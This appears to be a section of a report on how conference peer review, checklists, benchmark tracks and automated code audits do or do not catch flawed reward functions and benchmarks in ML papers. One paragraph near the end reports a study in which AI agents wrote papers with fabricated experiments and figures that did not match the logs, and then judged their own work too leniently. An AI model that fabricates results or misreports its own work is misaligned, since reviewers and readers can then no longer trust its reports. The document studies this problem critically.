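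AAAI, another large conference, comes closer. For 2026, it suggested that reviewers consider whether a paper reports "well-established and reasonable metrics" and whether better benchmarks exist. Asking about better benchmarks could be useful, but asking for well-established metrics could backfire, since ROUGE and G-mean are both well established. An author might have to defend replacing G-mean with a better measure but would not have to defend keeping it.

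ICML (2025) required reviewers to say whether they had checked any experimental designs, which ones, and which parts of the supplementary material they had read. The 2026 form has neither question. According to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, the 2025 reviews also had a field for methods and evaluation, so reviewers may have had a direct prompt to comment on the choice of benchmark.

NeurIPS encourages main-track authors to submit code but doesn't require it. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, where the code normally is, and NeurIPS doesn't ask them to run it. For those who want to, it gives security advice, such as using an isolated machine. ICML also encourages reviewers to read supplementary material but doesn't require it. ICML (2025) considered whether code was available when making decisions, but a reviewer can confirm that code exists without opening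 it.

NeurIPS reviewers also rate their confidence on a five-point scale. The lowest three levels, including the middle one, "fairly confident", include the statement that the reviewer did not carefully check the maths or other details. A reader who knows only that a paper passed review therefore can't tell whether anyone looked at its reward function.

| Conference | Closest question to the objective | Code |
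|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Are the methods appropriate? | Encouraged |
| ICML 2026 | Are the experiments well designed? | Reviewers needn't read supplements |
| ICML 2025 | Which experimental designs did you check? | Encouraged, and counts in the decision |
| AAAI 2026 | Are the metrics established and reasonable? Are there better benchmarks? | Asks whether the evaluation is replicable |

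### Checklists for authors

The checklists that authors fill in concentrate on replication. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the settings tried and how the authors chose among them, the exact number of runs, the average and variation of the results, and the computing equipment used. It also asks for a clear definition of the measure used to report results. This requirement would help with incomplete descriptions of rewards if reviewers counted the training reward as a measure, but a paper could still meet it by clearly defining a bad reward.

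In 2019 NeurIPS required an earlier version of this checklist. About 75% of the accepted papers that year came with code, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). NeurIPS (2022) asked authors whether they had included the code, data, exact command and software environment for their main results, for both the new method and the baselines. Someone who knew about the missing contact forces in Ant could use these details to check which version of MuJoCo a paper had used. ICML (2026) publishes the supplementary material of accepted papers, so such a check is possible years later.

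For theoretical results, NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* has authors state every assumption and prove every result. An experiment's objective plays a role similar to an assumption in a proof. If it is wrong, the conclusion can fail even when every later step is correct. A mathematician can trace a proof back to assumptions on the page, but the reward in an experiment is often in an imported library.

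One NeurIPS rule directly limits reuse. Under its code of ethics, authors should not use a dataset that its creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise it. This rule would rarely stop people from reusing a flawed objective. OpenAI advised people to stop using SWE-bench Verified but left it online, and Gym's maintainers kept the old versions of Ant available so that researchers could repeat earlier experiments.

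### How far experts agree

The NeurIPS organisers tested how consistent their reviews were in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of these papers, and the organisers estimated that rerunning the process would change about half of the accepted list. So acceptance alone is weak evidence of quality. But the experiments don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, because two committees can agree to accept a paper when neither has looked at its reward function.

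Bean and colleagues, whose review of 445 language-model benchmarks concerned exactly this kind of question, provide better evidence on what would happen if reviewers had to judge objectives. Their 29 experts used a detailed set of questions about what each benchmark claims to measure and how. For a random sample of 46 papers, two experts answered separately. Their agreement, averaged over 30 questions, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would produce. The formula is

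κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

where p is the share of matching answers and q the number of options. For a question with two options, 0.524 corresponds to the same answer in 76% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Experts who set out to judge validity, with more guidance than an ordinary reviewer gets, still often disagreed. A new box on the review form would therefore catch some bad objectives and miss others, and some authors would have to defend good ones.

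### What reviewers let through

The 445 benchmarks also show what reviewers accept, because all of them come from the proceedings of six leading conferences. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers, searched titles and abstracts for keywords, used a language model to narrow the results to 522, and selected the final set by hand.

Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they are trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. People disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example. Only 53.4% of the papers offer any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to, and the standard for evidence was low. Even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better could count. Just 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

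Many benchmarks also draw their questions from whatever was available. For 12.3% this was the only way of choosing questions, and another 27.0% did it in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the harm with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Even if every answer in the key were right, the benchmark could still mislead someone who wanted to know about mathematical ability in general.

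These figures show that reviewers at good conferences routinely accept benchmarks without much evidence of validity. They don't show how many of the benchmarks are invalid, since a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its paper never argues that it does. The experts judged the papers without re-solving the questions, so their review would have missed most of the wrong answers in MMLU or the unfair tests in SWE-bench. They do cover both problems in their checklist for benchmark developers, which includes verifying every item and checking any program that extracts answers from a model's output.

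Other methods use scores instead of expert judgement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity, meaning that scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together, and discriminant validity, meaning that scores on tests of different abilities don't. In principle, this check could expose a benchmark that measures the wrong thing even if its paper is persuasive.

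Studies of narrower errors have also found them in peer-reviewed papers. Most of the papers in the driving audit had passed review at top conferences and journals. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable, including ten from NeurIPS 2023 and six from ICML 2023. But they searched specifically for such papers, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is in the field. They also didn't show that the conclusions of all 23 were wrong.

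### Incentives

A standard benchmark lets researchers compare their results with earlier work, but they lose that comparison if they change the objective. NeurIPS reviewers consider whether a submission handles a difficult task better than previous work did. The handbook tells area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, to focus on core problems, and a missing critical baseline is one of its two examples. A paper with a corrected reward has no ready-made baselines, so its authors have to rerun the older methods.

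It is less certain whether these burdens are why flawed objectives survive, though there is some direct evidence. Intharah and colleagues found that authors mostly justified G-mean by its popularity. McLean and colleagues decided against writing a third Meta-World reward because it would have created another set of scores. Jaeger and colleagues designed their new driving reward to agree with the benchmark's flawed score.

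The driving papers are the best counterexample to the idea that flawed rewards persist because papers need comparable results. The five in the closer study that used CARLA each had a different reward, so their returns couldn't be compared, yet they were still published. Pressure to stay comparable therefore can't explain why most of those rewards contained the same mistake, and tuning by eye is a better explanation.

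The claim that corrections earn little credit is harder to establish. NeurIPS (2026) does require a result in its "Negative Results" category to contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. A paper showing that Ant's reward was off by at most 39 points would probably meet neither requirement, and nor would one reporting the repairs to the charging-station benchmark, which overturned no conclusion. These corrections are useful but dull, and a researcher who wants a publication has little reason to look for them.

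Many corrections do get published, however. *Artificial Intelligence* published the driving audit, and NeurIPS published Bean and colleagues' paper in its benchmark track in 2025. But we can't see the corrections that were rejected or never written. The claim that corrections go unrewarded is plausible, but it will remain largely conjecture until someone compares their acceptance rates and later citations with those of similar papers about new methods.

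Some proposals to reward reviewers could make this worse. In AIhub's *ICML2025 outstanding position paper interview with Jaeho Kim* (2025), Kim suggests having authors rate their reviewers, awarding digital badges to the best, and giving each reviewer an "impact score" based on later citations of the papers they reviewed. The proposal has no results yet, and better incentives might well produce more careful reviews. But SMAC and Meta-World became popular despite their flawed rewards, so their reviewers would have received high impact scores despite missing the flaws.

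### Should maintainers do the checking?

Reviewers who don't inspect the reward function have a good defence. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to Paper Copilot. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (2026) that submissions are growing exponentially while the pool of good reviewers grows much more slowly. ICML's 2026 reviewers had four weeks for all their papers.

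Asking reviewers to audit shared software would also waste a lot of effort. If 1,000 papers use the same environment, and three reviewers per paper each spend four hours checking the environment's reward function, they spend 12,000 hours on the same code. A maintainer who knows the software could check it properly in a week, and every later paper would benefit. Maintainers can also fix the problems they find, whereas a reviewer can only report them in the review of one paper.

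Maintainers often don't do this work. It took five years to restore Ant's missing contact forces to the default task, and reports about SMAC's reward stayed open for more than three. Sometimes nobody is left to make the changes. Of the 18 reinforcement-learning libraries that Hundal and colleagues list, six had received no code changes since 2022 or earlier, including Baselines, which contains the original PPO and was last changed in 2020.

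The defence doesn't apply to objectives that authors write themselves, either. Each CARLA team chose its own reward, so it had no maintainer to rely on. A reviewer with the formula could have compared the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked in a few minutes. But only one of the ten papers in the closer study described its task completely, so the reviewer would often have had to ask for the missing details first.

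A sensible division of work would make maintainers responsible for shared code and reviewers responsible for what is specific to the paper. Reviewers would ask which version of the environment the experiments used, whether the baselines used the same one, and how any new reward scores a few obviously good and bad outcomes. These checks don't require running code. They would have caught the mixed Meta-World scores and the worst driving rewards, but not SMAC's points for healing or the loss of Ant's contact forces. Nobody has tested how well reviewers would carry them out.

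### Benchmark tracks and refutations

NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and evaluations, and its instructions are much closer to what the cases require. NeurIPS (2026) asks every reviewer in this track to consider what a submission claims its evaluation can show. For a new dataset, authors must state which claims it supports, under what assumptions and with what limits. If the main contribution is reusable software, authors must provide the code, and reviewers must verify that it is accessible and runs.

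The track explicitly includes reinforcement-learning environments but classes them as datasets. The mandatory checks for datasets are that the description file is valid, the information on biases and intended uses is complete, reviewers can get the data, and the paper follows the anonymity rules. An automated report helps by testing links and looking for missing information. An environment could pass all of these checks even if its reward were always zero, as AntMaze's once was. A reviewer would have to notice the problem while assessing the paper's general quality.

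Reviewers in the track also assess a benchmark only when someone submits it. A later paper that trains on the benchmark goes to the main track, where reviewers use the ordinary form. The track can therefore reduce the number of new flawed objectives without doing much about old ones. Its effect is not yet known, because NeurIPS scheduled the 2026 decisions for 24 September and errors in benchmarks can take years to surface.

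The track's category for replications, audits and stress tests is more promising for critiques of old objectives. NeurIPS accepts negative results there if the analysis is rigorous, and authors can show originality by exposing how an existing evaluation fails. Unlike the main track's "Negative Results" category, it doesn't require the results to be surprising. This is close to the refutations track that some researchers want, but a paper must still offer "meaningful insights", which a small bug fix may not.

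A dedicated refutations track would give critics a publication and readers a place to look up known problems, but it wouldn't put corrections in front of the people who need them. The published warnings about Meta-World's new reward were in a footnote and an appendix, where people copying scores could miss them. A separate paper would be easier to find, but only for someone who already suspects a problem. A warning that appears when a program loads the environment would reach every user.

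### Automated code audits

Automated audits could do some of the reading that reviewers have no time for. Agents4Science, a Stanford-hosted conference for research done with AI agents, has published audits of submitted code. One of them, the *Detailed Code Audit Report*, covers a submission in which an agent plans an office building. The agent chooses a design, then a construction method, then a way of operating the building, with three options each time.

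The audit found a serious flaw in the code, which used only the last of the network's three layers to choose actions when testing the trained agent. The mistake was in three files, so it affected all the main evaluations. The audit also found a script that couldn't run, missing data, and code that used 14 inputs where the paper described 20. Most human reviewers wouldn't look for these problems, and few would find them all.

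But the audit seems to have misjudged its main finding. It warns that the faulty line would produce wrong results, but the line as quoted multiplies a layer that takes 64 numbers by a state with 14, which would stop the program with an error. If so, the published results can't have come from this code, which is a more serious problem than the one reported. Running the program would have shown whether it fails.

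Automated reviewers can also be too generous, particularly about their own work. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a test in which nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. Reviewers found integrity problems in 114 of the 135, including experiments that never took place and figures that didn't match the logs. They also judged 58 of 64 assessments the agents made of their own papers too lenient. The reviewers found many of the problems only because they had the logs and code as well as the papers.

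Checks of this kind compare a paper with what its authors or agents did. They work well for implementation flaws and fabricated results, but a design flaw creates no mismatch. The Agents4Science audit passes the office-building reward because the code matches the formula in the paper. It doesn't assess whether the formula is sensible, for example whether new construction jobs should offset carbon emissions. Three decisions with three options each allow only 27 plans, so an auditor could have calculated the reward for every one and checked whether anybody would want the best-scoring building.
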